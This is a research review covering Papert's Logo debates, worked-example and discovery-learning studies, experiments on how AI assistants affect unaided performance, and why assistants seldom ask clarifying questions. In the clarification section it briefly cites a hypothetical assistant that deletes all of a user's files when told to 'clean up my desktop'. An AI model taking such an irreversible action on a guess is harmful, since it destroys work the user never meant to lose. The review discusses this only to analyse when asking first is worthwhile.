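Papert thought technocentrism was built into a kind of experiment he called the treatment model, in which the experimenter gives Logo to one group and not to another, keeps everything else the same, and tests both. He accepted that this was good science for some purposes, such as testing a drug that lowers blood pressure. But if a doctor gives hospital patients a fertility drug and none of them has a baby, the result doesn't show whether the drug works, because other conditions for having a baby were missing. Similarly, failing to build an igloo in Boston in midsummer doesn't show that ice is a bad building material. Papert thought Logo could be powerful as part of a culture, meaning the shared projects, habits and talk of the people using it, but that outside one it was just isolated technical knowledge.

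His example of such a culture was a science class in New York whose teacher, George Franz, challenged pupils to build devices that measured time. Some used sand running out of a plastic container, some made pendulums, and some wrote clocks in Logo. Because everyone knew a little Logo, pupils who had built sand clocks could understand the programs too. Some pupils who had resisted learning about variables now asked about them because they needed them for their clocks. At another school, which Papert did not name, pupils learned a fixed sequence of commands. They sat at their computers with their backs to the teacher and had to turn away from their screens when the teacher called for attention. Papert thought it absurd to look for "the effect of Logo" in whatever these two classrooms had in common.

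Papert also rejected using planning as the test. Some children plan their programs carefully, but others try things and look at the results, and for them Logo was a relief from a style that school had pressed on them. A test of planning would count that as failure. In *New Theories for New Learnings* (Papert, 1984), he had already complained that people credited him with the view that programming directly improves planning. He said his view was that knowing how to program gives teachers and pupils an opportunity, which they then have to use.

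Papert's most radical objection was to holding everything else constant in an experiment. If adding computers changes so little that the rest of the school stays the same, he reasoned, not much can come of it. If it changes a lot, a psychologist will call the experiment unscientific because too many things changed at once. Papert argued that the things that matter, such as the teachers' enthusiasm or a "learning disabled" pupil becoming the school's computer expert, work together and cannot be isolated.

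Much of this is right. The Bank Street studies tested one skill in one school, and they can't rule out benefits elsewhere. The later experiments also support Papert's view that the same language can have different effects depending on how it is used. But they suggest that explicit teaching makes the difference, which is awkward for Papert because he had written so warmly about learning without it. Pea and Kurland also agreed that Logo does nothing by itself. They disagreed with Papert about whether his book had told teachers what else was needed, and the Bank Street teachers had tried to do what they thought it said.

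Papert also treated positive and negative results differently. He wrote that Pea's finding had "no force whatsoever" if one sees Logo as part of a culture, but he welcomed Clements and Gullo's experiment, which used the treatment model. A few years later, Papert and Harel cited "statistically hard evidence" from Harel's own experiment that children who wrote software about fractions got more out of their teacher's lessons on the subject. This is partly defensible, because a single success shows that an effect is possible and a single failure doesn't rule it out. Papert also admitted that he would be surprised if Clements and Gullo's results were repeated for all children. But a school deciding what to do with its computers needs to know what will probably happen, and Pea and Kurland had already distinguished what programming can do from what it will do.

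A more serious problem is that the theory becomes hard to refute. If the only sign that a classroom has the right culture is that its children do well, no result can count against Papert. He could have avoided this by stating the conditions in advance, as a doctor can for a fertility drug. He partly did so in his 1984 talk, which gave conditions specific enough to test. He compared giving a class one computer with giving it one pencil, and said that children needed free access, time to relax with the machine, and other people around them who used it.

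The same argument weakens predictions about AI assistants. If it is meaningless to ask what Logo does to children, it is equally meaningless to ask what an answer-first assistant does to them, or whether an assistant that asks questions does better. Someone who accepts Papert's reply can only make predictions about an assistant used by certain people for certain purposes. Experimenters can still test his claim about whose purpose the work serves, because it is a prediction of this kind. His complaint about scarcity applies much less to assistants than it did to Logo, because anyone with a phone can use one at any time, much like a pencil.

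### How much help beginners need

The Logo experiments became part of a wider argument about how much teachers should tell their pupils. In *Should There Be a Three-Strikes Rule Against Pure Discovery Learning?*, the psychologist Richard Mayer (2004) used them as one of three cases against pure discovery learning. The other two were studies in which pupils had to discover rules for solving problems, and studies of Piaget's conservation tasks, where a child has to understand, for example, that pouring water into a taller glass does not change how much there is. Mayer concluded that in all three, pupils learned more with guidance than when teachers left them to discover things alone. He agreed that learners build their own knowledge, but objected that teachers had taken this to mean that learners must always be visibly doing something, when a pupil who sits and reads an explanation may be building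 a lot of knowledge.

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) went further in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, and named Papert as a supporter of minimal guidance. They argued from cognitive load theory, a theory about limited attention that Levin and colleagues later used in favour of AI assistants. A beginner who searches for a solution must keep track of the goal, the current state of the problem and the moves already tried. This leaves little attention for noticing why the right move works, so the beginner may reach the answer and still not know how to solve the next problem.

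Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007) replied that two of the criticised methods, problem-based learning and inquiry learning, include a lot of guidance. Teachers break up the problem, ask pupils to explain their thinking, and give short lessons when needed. Papert could have said the same, since he had never meant to leave children alone with the machine. In the 1984 talk he expected children to teach one another the basics, and he praised a second-grade class in Pittsburgh where pupils had to ask three other children before asking the teacher. The teacher would then have time to notice who was stuck or who could be doing something more exciting.

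The best evidence on this dispute supports both sides, because they were often talking about different things. *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of 164 studies. Learners who had to discover something without help did worse than those who received explicit instruction, by 0.38 standard deviations. But when discovery came with support, such as feedback, worked examples or requests to explain, learners did better than with other kinds of instruction, by 0.30 standard deviations. The Logo instructor who suggested that a child walk in a circle was giving this kind of support. The "stand-alone" Logo centres that Pea and Kurland heard teachers describe excitedly were probably closer to unassisted discovery.

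Explicit teaching can produce more than rote learning. Many children change several things at once in an experiment, so they cannot tell which one made the difference. In a review of earlier work, Lorch et al. (2010) reported that teaching children to change one thing at a time brings rapid gains that last and generally transfer well to other tasks. In Papert's terms, these children learned a powerful idea from a teacher and then used it for themselves.

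The two sides still disagree, but their positions have moved closer together. *Let's Talk Evidence* (de Jong et al., 2023) defended inquiry against new criticism from Sweller, Kirschner and others, and recommended combining it with direct instruction in proportions that depend on the subject, the pupils and what they are supposed to learn. This recommendation doesn't settle which pupils should be given the solution, or when.

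### When a supplied solution helps

Sweller had good reason to doubt that beginners should work everything out themselves. In an algebra experiment, Sweller and Cooper (1985) gave some students a series of problems to solve. Other students got the same problems in pairs and studied a written solution to the first of each pair before solving the second. The students who studied solutions finished the practice sooner and then made fewer mistakes on a test of similar problems, though they did no better on problems of a different kind. Barbieri and colleagues (2023) combined 55 studies of this "worked-example effect" in mathematics and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations. The benefit was smaller in studies where the examples came with prompts asking students to explain the solution to themselves, so adding a question to a good answer does not automatically improve it.

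These results count against the simplest version of Papert's case. A worked example shows learners exactly what they are supposed to learn, and beginners often learn more from it than from trying to work it out themselves. The earlier suggestion that an answer does the most harm when it covers the point of the exercise holds for learners who could have worked out that point with reasonable effort, but much less for those who had little chance of doing so.

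But a worked example shows the steps as well as the answer, and in Sweller and Cooper's experiment students had to solve a similar problem straight afterwards. A child who reads why the Turtle has to turn 120 degrees to draw a triangle gets both the explanation and the practice only if she then writes a similar program, such as one for a pentagon, instead of copying the 120 and moving on. An answer-first assistant can write excellent worked examples, but the conversation includes no practice unless the user asks for another problem and tries it.

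The advantage of worked examples also disappears as people learn. Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) taught trade apprentices to write programs for industrial control circuits. At first the apprentices learned more from worked examples, but once they had more experience, they learned more from solving problems. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. One explanation is that someone who already knows the method gains nothing from reading it again and has to divert attention to matching the explanation with what they know. Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025) combined 60 studies and found that beginners did about 0.5 standard deviations better with more assistance, while more knowledgeable learners did about 0.4 standard deviations better with less.

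Research on what Manu Kapur calls productive failure shows that the timing of instruction matters too. His *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014) describes an experiment in which one group of ninth graders invented ways to measure which of several football players scored most consistently, before anyone had taught them about standard deviation. They came up with many methods, nearly all inadequate, and then a teacher explained the standard one. Another group had the lesson first and solved problems afterwards. Both groups calculated standard deviation equally well, but the students who had struggled first understood the concept better and applied it better to new problems.

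Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 53 studies of this kind and found an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations for problem-solving before instruction. However, the results favoured instruction first for children in second to fifth grade and for general skills not tied to a particular subject. Many of Papert's Logo pupils were that young, and planning is one of those general skills. Productive failure also depends on someone eventually supplying the solution, so it doesn't support using an assistant that keeps asking questions and never answers them.

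Koedinger and Aleven (2007) named the general problem in *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors*. They worked on educational software that follows a student's solution step by step and can offer hints. Giving information saves time and stops students from floundering, but it can also let them get through a problem without thinking. Withholding it makes them do the work, which may teach them more or may just waste their time. They called this a dilemma because no existing theory could predict the right balance for a particular student and topic.

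The last hint in such software usually gives the answer to the step, and some students click straight through to it. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) looked at how long students using a geometry tutor spent thinking after seeing that final hint. Those who spent longer learned more. This is only a correlation, and more conscientious students may both pause longer and learn more. But it fits the idea that some students were using the answer as a worked example.

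These experiments suggest that a complete solution helps a novice who doesn't yet know enough to make a useful attempt, or who has made one and got stuck, as long as it shows the reasoning and the novice then tries a similar problem alone. The solution replaces needed practice when the learner could have produced it with some effort, or when the learner doesn't practise afterwards. For the child drawing a house, an explanation of the 120-degree turn is probably most useful just after her program has drawn half a hexagon. When she later wants to draw a pentagon, she should have the chance to divide 360 by five before anyone tells her the answer.

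## How quickly does an answer-first assistant weaken unaided work?

In the experiments on worked examples, a researcher decided when each learner saw a solution, but people with an AI assistant can have every answer as soon as they want it. In several recent studies, researchers gave people such an assistant, took it away, and looked at how well they worked without it.

Randomised experiments support the claim that a few minutes of using an assistant are enough to weaken unaided work. The evidence is much weaker on whether the effect builds up fast in people who use an assistant every day, and on whether it fades once they stop. Both questions need studies that follow people for months.

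### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems in about 13 minutes. Roughly half of them had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, which ranged from one-step calculations such as 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step ones. The model already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Participants had been told that the assistant would be missing for some problems, but not when. The sidebar disappeared after the twelfth problem, and everyone did the same last three alone.

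Participants could answer a problem or press a button to skip it. Those who answered wrong saw the correct solution. Because wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues took skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

The second experiment repeated the first with 667 people and a short pretest. The third used reading questions in the style of the SAT, an American college entrance test, and gave 201 people five questions for practice and three for the test. In all three experiments, people who had used the assistant did worse without it than people who never had it:

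| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the three experiments, the gaps in problems solved are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations, all statistically significant. The gap in skipping is significant in the first experiment (0.27) and the third (0.42), but not in the second (0.10).

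The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 with the assistant, so the control group lost many more of its weakest members. If everyone who was dropped would have scored zero on the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55 percent. Although that assumption is extreme, the uneven exclusions mean the first experiment can't establish the effect by itself.

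Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and fixed it in the second experiment by giving everyone the pretest before the assistant appeared. The new exclusion rule removed about 12 percent of one group and 13 percent of the other. The gap shrank to six percentage points, about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. It remained among people who had got the whole pretest right. Those who had used the assistant solved 78 percent of the problems, compared with 85 percent for those who never had it.

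Another difference between the groups, the advice they received, is harder to dismiss and may explain some of the gap. In the second experiment, the instructions encouraged only the control group to use pen and paper and take their time. In the reading experiment, the control group was again encouraged to take its time and, during practice, had a panel of tips such as reading the question first.

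Even so, it is reasonable to accept that a short session with an assistant can make people do somewhat worse immediately afterwards than if they had never used it. This is dependence as defined earlier, but the evidence covers only a few minutes and tasks that paid the same however well people did.

### Who did worst

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people with the assistant how they had used it. Most, 61 percent, said they had mainly used it to get answers. Another 27 percent had asked for hints or clarification, and 12 percent had not used it. Their results differed a lot (the pretest figures here follow from the average changes that Liu and colleagues report):

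| Use of the assistant | People | Solved in pretest | Solved in test | Skipped in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Had it but didn't use it | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

The people who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, so nearly all the harm was among those who asked for answers. This gives some support to the idea that assistants should hold back answers. So does a school trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which a tutor designed to guide students did less harm than plain GPT-4.

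But Liu and colleagues assigned people only to have the assistant or not. People chose whether to ask it for answers, and those who did may have been less interested in fractions or more eager to finish and collect the $3.40 payment. Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison is not necessarily causal, though they also note that the groups didn't differ significantly on the pretest.

The pretest is weak evidence that the groups were comparable. The people who ignored the assistant worked alone, just like the control group, and started only two points ahead of it, yet they finished 12 points ahead. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, in ways that the pretest's three easy sums didn't detect. The opposite difference could explain part of the low score of the people who asked for answers. To find out how much, an experimenter would have to decide at random who gets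 answers and who gets hints.

### Missed practice, less effort or lost ability

Liu and colleagues' result has three possible explanations. People who copied answers may have missed the practice that the control group got, become less willing to try, or lost some of the ability they started with. Only the last would mean that the assistant made anyone worse at fractions.

The fall from 76 to 65 percent among people who asked for answers looks like a loss of ability, and Liu and colleagues note that this group declined relative to its own pretest. But the test was harder than the pretest. All three pretest problems took one step, such as 2/3 × 1/2. The test had one problem of that kind, one with two steps and one with three:

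- (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5
- (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4)
- 3/4 ÷ 1/2

Someone whose ability had not changed could easily score lower on these harder problems. The control group scored 76 percent and then 77, but practice may well have improved their ability enough to offset the added difficulty. The figures are therefore consistent with one group learning from practice and the other not, without anyone losing ability.

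The test also directly rewarded practice. Its first problem was an exact repeat of one from the practice round, and its second contained the same sum in brackets, 2/3 + 1/4. Anyone who had worked out that sum by hand (11/12) had already done part of two of the three test problems. People who had copied the final answer had also seen the practice problem, but had no reason to work out the sum.

Missed practice explains the reading results less well. Adults who have read for decades will not get much better at it by answering five questions, although the control group could have got used to the format, since every question was about how the writer of one short text would respond to another. Reduced effort seems a more natural explanation. People who had just had their reading done for them skipped 8 percent of the questions, compared with 1 percent in the control group. Clicking an answer within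 five seconds counted as skipping.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might try less. Instant answers may make people expect problems to take less time, so ordinary work starts to feel slow, and people who don't work alone never find out what they can do. The second reason is close to the claim about lost confidence that Papert took from Illich. But none of the experiments measured these beliefs. If lost confidence were the main cause, skipping should probably have risen before scores fell. In the second experiment, scores fell clearly, but the rise in skipping could have been chance.

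Skipping can't explain the whole gap. Skipped problems counted as unsolved, but people who had used the assistant also gave more wrong answers. In the first experiment, they answered 23 percent of the problems incorrectly, compared with 15 percent in the control group. In the other two experiments, the figures were 19 percent compared with 16 percent, and 16 percent compared with 10 percent. Some of these wrong answers could still reflect low effort, since people may have guessed carelessly instead of skipping.

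Two changes to the design would help separate the explanations. The first is to add a third group that spends the practice period on something unrelated. If people who had used the assistant did as well on the test as this group, they would only have missed practice. If they did worse, using the assistant must have had some further effect. The second is to pay participants for correct answers, which would show how much of the gap disappears when people have a reason to try. Missed practice is currently the most likely explanation of the fraction results, and lower effort probably contributes, but there is no good evidence that anyone lost an ability in 15 minutes.

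### Learning a new skill

Most of the people in those experiments already knew how to handle fractions. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people learning something new. Its 52 participants were programmers, most with at least four years' experience, who had never used Trio, a set of tools for writing Python programs that do several things at once. One task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run. Everyone had instructions, examples and web search, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete code. Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

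The programmers with the assistant scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. They also weren't significantly faster on average, because some spent a long time composing questions. But they all finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without the assistant ran out of time.

This is a fairly pure case of failing to learn, since nobody had any knowledge of Trio to lose. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and think that how many errors people ran into explains much of it. The typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors, and the typical programmer with it ran into one. Some errors, such as forgetting to make the program wait for a task to finish, can't be fixed without understanding how Trio works. The groups differed most on quiz questions about finding mistakes in code, as Papert, who valued debugging highly,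 would have expected.

Shen and Tamkin also sorted people by how they had used the assistant. Four who only asked for code averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Four others kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code, and they averaged 24 percent and took much longer. Seven who asked only about concepts and dealt with their own errors averaged 65 percent. The highest average, 86 percent, came from people who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions until they understood it. They got the answer first and still learned, as a student does from a good worked example. But there were only two, and they had chosen to work that way, as had Liu and colleagues' hint-seekers.

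In two pilot studies by Shen and Tamkin, between a quarter and a third of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, even after a warning. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. When researchers only ask people not to use AI, their control group may include people who used it, which would normally make any harm look smaller than it is.

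### Studies that found no harm

Other short experiments have had different results. Contractor and Reyes (2026) is the clearest counterexample in a review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). In that supervised experiment with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained most. Those who had used the assistant to write text for them lost their advantage when they no longer had access to it. The review also describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues (2025) in which ChatGPT improved users' essays but did not detectably change what they learned.

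*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) likewise reports no sign of harm. In this randomised experiment, people looked for the root cause of a problem, then answered questions about the task without AI. Those who had used an assistant kept some of their advantage. However, the questions came immediately after the task, so people could do well by remembering what the assistant had told them. Unlike Liu and colleagues' participants, they did not have to solve a new problem.

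In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with an assistant did better while they had it but showed no reliable advantage afterwards. Yet they rated their unaided performance higher than the control group, who never had the assistant, rated theirs. Among 97 people, those who did best with the assistant tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Only the subgroup who had put most of their own reasoning into words while using the assistant differed significantly from the control group, and they did better.

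The difference between these results and the harmful ones may depend on whether people could have managed without the assistant. Liu and colleagues tried to exclude anyone who couldn't do simple fractions, and 22 of Shen and Tamkin's 26 unassisted programmers finished both tasks. In both cases the assistant mostly replaced work that people could do and would have learned from. An assistant that explains a concept or finds a cause people would otherwise have missed gives them something the control group never gets. This agrees with the older research on worked examples, but it is a guess made after the fact, which these experiments weren't designed to test.

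### Weeks and months

A review of AI and skills, *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), reports that most current evidence covers individual performance over minutes to weeks. Longer studies tend to be less well controlled.

In a randomised study, *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT, and the others could use only notes, books and ordinary web searches. Forty-five days later, 85 of the 120 students took a surprise test. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5 percent right and the others 68.5 percent, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

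The ChatGPT group also studied less, averaging 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap shrank by about two fifths but stayed significant. So part of the harm may have come from students with ChatGPT stopping sooner. This hardly matters to a teacher, since an assistant makes it possible to stop sooner, but a student deciding how to spend a fixed three hours would care more about the adjusted figure.

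Barcaui concluded that the ChatGPT group forgot faster. The data can't show this, because there was no test straight after the talks. The article's forgetting curves assume that both groups started at 100 percent, but the ChatGPT group may have learned less and then forgotten at the same rate. Each student also presented only one topic, while the test drew evenly on all of them, so it isn't clear how much of the test covered what a student had prepared. Barcaui also did not check whether the other group avoided AI. The study is still useful evidence that a difference in learning can be visible six weeks later. It involved only one assignment, so it can't show whether harm grows with use.

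The most relevant data on this question come from schools. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. In the longer run, their entrance examination results also suffered. This is what one would expect if assistants were doing the homework. But the study was not a randomised experiment, so its conclusion depends on how well Strömberg and colleagues allowed for other differences between students who took up AI and those who didn't.

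In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested 67 people in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether news pictures with headlines were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they had it. But their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower at the end of the last session than at the end of the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

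The scores from the start of each session suggest something milder than growing dependence. They fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. If people were losing their ability to spot fakes, they should have arrived at the last session clearly worse than at the first. They seem to have been worse mainly just after using the chatbot, and to have partly recovered between sessions. Rani and colleagues suggest short-term dependence or tiredness as explanations. They had no group that judged the news without a chatbot, so they can't tell these apart, or rule out that people got bored with the task by the third session.

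Rani and colleagues also looked at what the chatbot did in each conversation. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions were better at spotting fakes before they had its help (a correlation of 0.46), and people whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start were worse (−0.31). But a chatbot may ask more questions of someone who already has good arguments, in which case skill led to the questions. They tested about 20 such features, so a few of the correlations could also be due to chance.

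### Doctors who used AI every week

None of these studies can easily detect a loss of ability in people who had already mastered a skill. Colonoscopy studies are better suited to this, because hospitals record how often each doctor finds something. The AI in the colonoscopy studies marks suspected growths on the screen while the doctor is looking for them, so although it isn't a chatbot, it too supplies answers before anyone has asked.

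Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, the rate on days without AI was 22.4 percent. If the AI caused this drop, three months were enough to weaken a skill that each doctor had practised on more than 2,000 patients.

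Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no centres without AI for comparison.

One of their own figures also suggests that another factor was involved. On days when the AI was switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, still less than before they had it. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems help doctors find more. Either the doctors had worsened too much for the AI to make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the extra work left less time to look. Budzyń and colleagues did not have data on how long each examination took.

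A later study found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI aid. The doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 29.7 percent of examinations before and 30.0 percent after. Mori worked on both studies, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, so the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

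That would fit the partial recovery between Rani and colleagues' sessions, but the Norwegian study has another possible explanation. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced ones did find more with the AI, and their unaided work was no worse afterwards. But the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and trainees would normally improve in that time. Without a group of trainees who never had the AI, nobody can tell whether it held them back.

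To measure how fast an effect grows, an experimenter would have to assign people to different amounts of use, include a comparison group without the assistant, and test everyone unaided several times, including some weeks after access to the assistant ends. Barcaui had a comparison group but tested people only once. Rani and colleagues tested people repeatedly, without a comparison group. Liu and colleagues have the best evidence for an immediate effect, but they do not know whether it lasted until the next day.

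## When should an assistant ask before it answers, and what can it ask?

In the fraction experiments, people who typed "answer?" were asking for the answer, and they got it. Assistants also tend to answer immediately when a request is too vague to answer well. Asking a question first can prevent a wrong guess or get people to think, but a question that does one doesn't necessarily do the other.

### Why assistants answer at once

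After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually tune it on people's preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters read a conversation, compare possible next replies and choose the better one, and the training makes replies like the chosen ones more likely.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that questions are at a disadvantage when raters judge them before anybody has responded. For example, if someone asks about football without saying which game they mean, one reply might assume American football and give a full answer, while another asks which kind. The question looks incomplete to the rater beside the answer, even if the answer is about the wrong sport.

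Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), made the same argument and added that raters don't know what the user wanted. Raters may also favour a long reply that covers every case because someone else will have to read it. Herlihy and colleagues had a language model classify 600 requests from a public chatbot dataset, and it classified more than 23 percent as lacking something important. In one, the user asked for parking near 72nd Street without naming a city. GPT-4 mostly answered such requests directly or hedged by listing many possibilities.

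People in conversation establish common ground, a shared understanding of what each person means, by asking for clarification, following up and acknowledging what they have heard. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had models write the expert's next message in 300 conversations between people, including English lessons. The models' messages were on average 77.5 percent less likely than the experts' to do any of these things. When one student described being leader of the class, a bit like a president or mayor, the human teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 offered congratulations and remarked on the responsibility without checking what the student meant. Some experimental evidence suggests that preference training causes this gap.

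Shaikh and colleagues then trained a small open model and tested it during training. Training it to imitate example replies made no measurable difference, but the longer they trained it on preferences, the less its questions and acknowledgements matched the places where people had used them. In the preference data, 13.8 percent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. Those preferences were synthetic, but models that other researchers had trained on real people's ratings also used fewer questions and acknowledgements after that training.

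Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, found the same pattern in real chat logs. Assistants asked for clarification in 2 percent of their turns and gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent. The 2 percent is weaker evidence against AI assistants than it seems, because people playing the assistant in another dataset asked for clarification just as rarely. But those people gave too much in only 5 percent of turns, and their users seldom had to correct them or reword a request. The tasks differed, so this comparison is rough.

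Models sometimes miss ambiguity, but even when they can recognise it, they rarely ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, such as who played Annie, a role that different actresses took in 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly said yes for 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. This somewhat overstates their ability to recognise ambiguity, since many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. When the models were simply given the questions, even the one that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5 percent of the time. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less, although the passages could not show which Annie the user meant.

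### Newer models ask more

Most of these figures describe models from 2023 to early 2025 and are now out of date. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 500 invented requests that each lacked crucial information, and used another model to mark the replies. The average score for asking clarifying questions was 24 percent, and 12 of the older models scored under 10 percent. But GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, then among the newest, scored between 62 and 81 percent.

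Developers now want assistants to ask in some situations. In its published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Under these rules, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Is That Clear?* that assistants increasingly ask about preferences before recommending anything.

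Models still differ widely in how often they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested three models from late 2025 on office tasks whose instructions left something out. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The paper calls GPT-5.2's behaviour over-asking, which seems harsh when every task lacked something, though some of the gaps were harmless. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models told to clarify either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

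### What a question is worth

A good assistant would ask only some of the time. The usual rule is to ask when the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the burden of asking. Decision theorists call that improvement the value of information, and Gulati and colleagues trace the idea to papers from 1956 and 1966.

Suppose a manager asks for a chart of sales by quarter. The assistant puts the odds at 0.6 that she means calendar quarters and 0.4 that she means the company's fiscal quarters. A chart that fits is worth 10 to her, on whatever scale she likes, and one that doesn't fit is worth 2, since she can reuse the layout. If the assistant draws the likelier chart at once, its expected value is

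0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8.

If the assistant asks and she answers, the chart is worth 10. The question therefore adds 3.2, and it is worth asking if the time, effort and annoyance it causes her amount to less than that. In general, when a request has two possible readings, a question that settles which is right is worth the chance of guessing wrong multiplied by the difference in value between an answer that fits and one that doesn't, here 0.4 × 8.

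This is why an ambiguous request doesn't always call for a question. If the odds were 0.9 to 0.1, asking would add only 0.8, and most people would rather have the chart. The stakes matter as much as the odds. In the desktop example, mistakenly deleting the files might be worth −20 to the user. Even with a 90 percent chance that the assistant has understood correctly, acting at once would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so asking would add 3.

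The assistant can also hedge by drawing both charts. This might be worth only 8 to the manager, whichever chart she meant, because she has to look through two. That is still better than guessing, and it reduces the value of a question from 3.2 to 2. Hedging works less well when there are many possibilities. In simulated requests for film recommendations, Herlihy and colleagues found that when a request mentioned at most one of the user's wishes, asking a few questions first led to better-fitting films than answering immediately or hedging. The advantage shrank as requests became more complete. Their simulated user always answered patiently and truthfully, so the simulation understates the drawbacks of asking.

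A question is also worth less if the user can't answer it. If there is only an even chance that the manager knows which quarters her boss wants, the 3.2 falls to 1.6. *Asking What Matters* (2026) applies this to software work by training a small model to favour questions that are relevant to the task and that users can answer. The model did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 3.0 questions on average instead of 5.1.

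Timing matters when the assistant works through many steps. Gulati and colleagues withheld part of an agent's instructions and then supplied it at different points. In one set of tasks, the missing part was the goal. Agents that never received it succeeded at least once in three tries on 40 percent of the tasks. The figure was 78 percent when they received the goal a tenth of the way through, but 50 percent when they received it three tenths of the way through, so the delay removed about three quarters of the benefit. Supplying missing inputs late, such as which data source to use, did less harm, probably because an agent can find some of them on its own. The manager's assistant should ask about the quarters early, before many steps depend on them.

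### Simulating the user's reply

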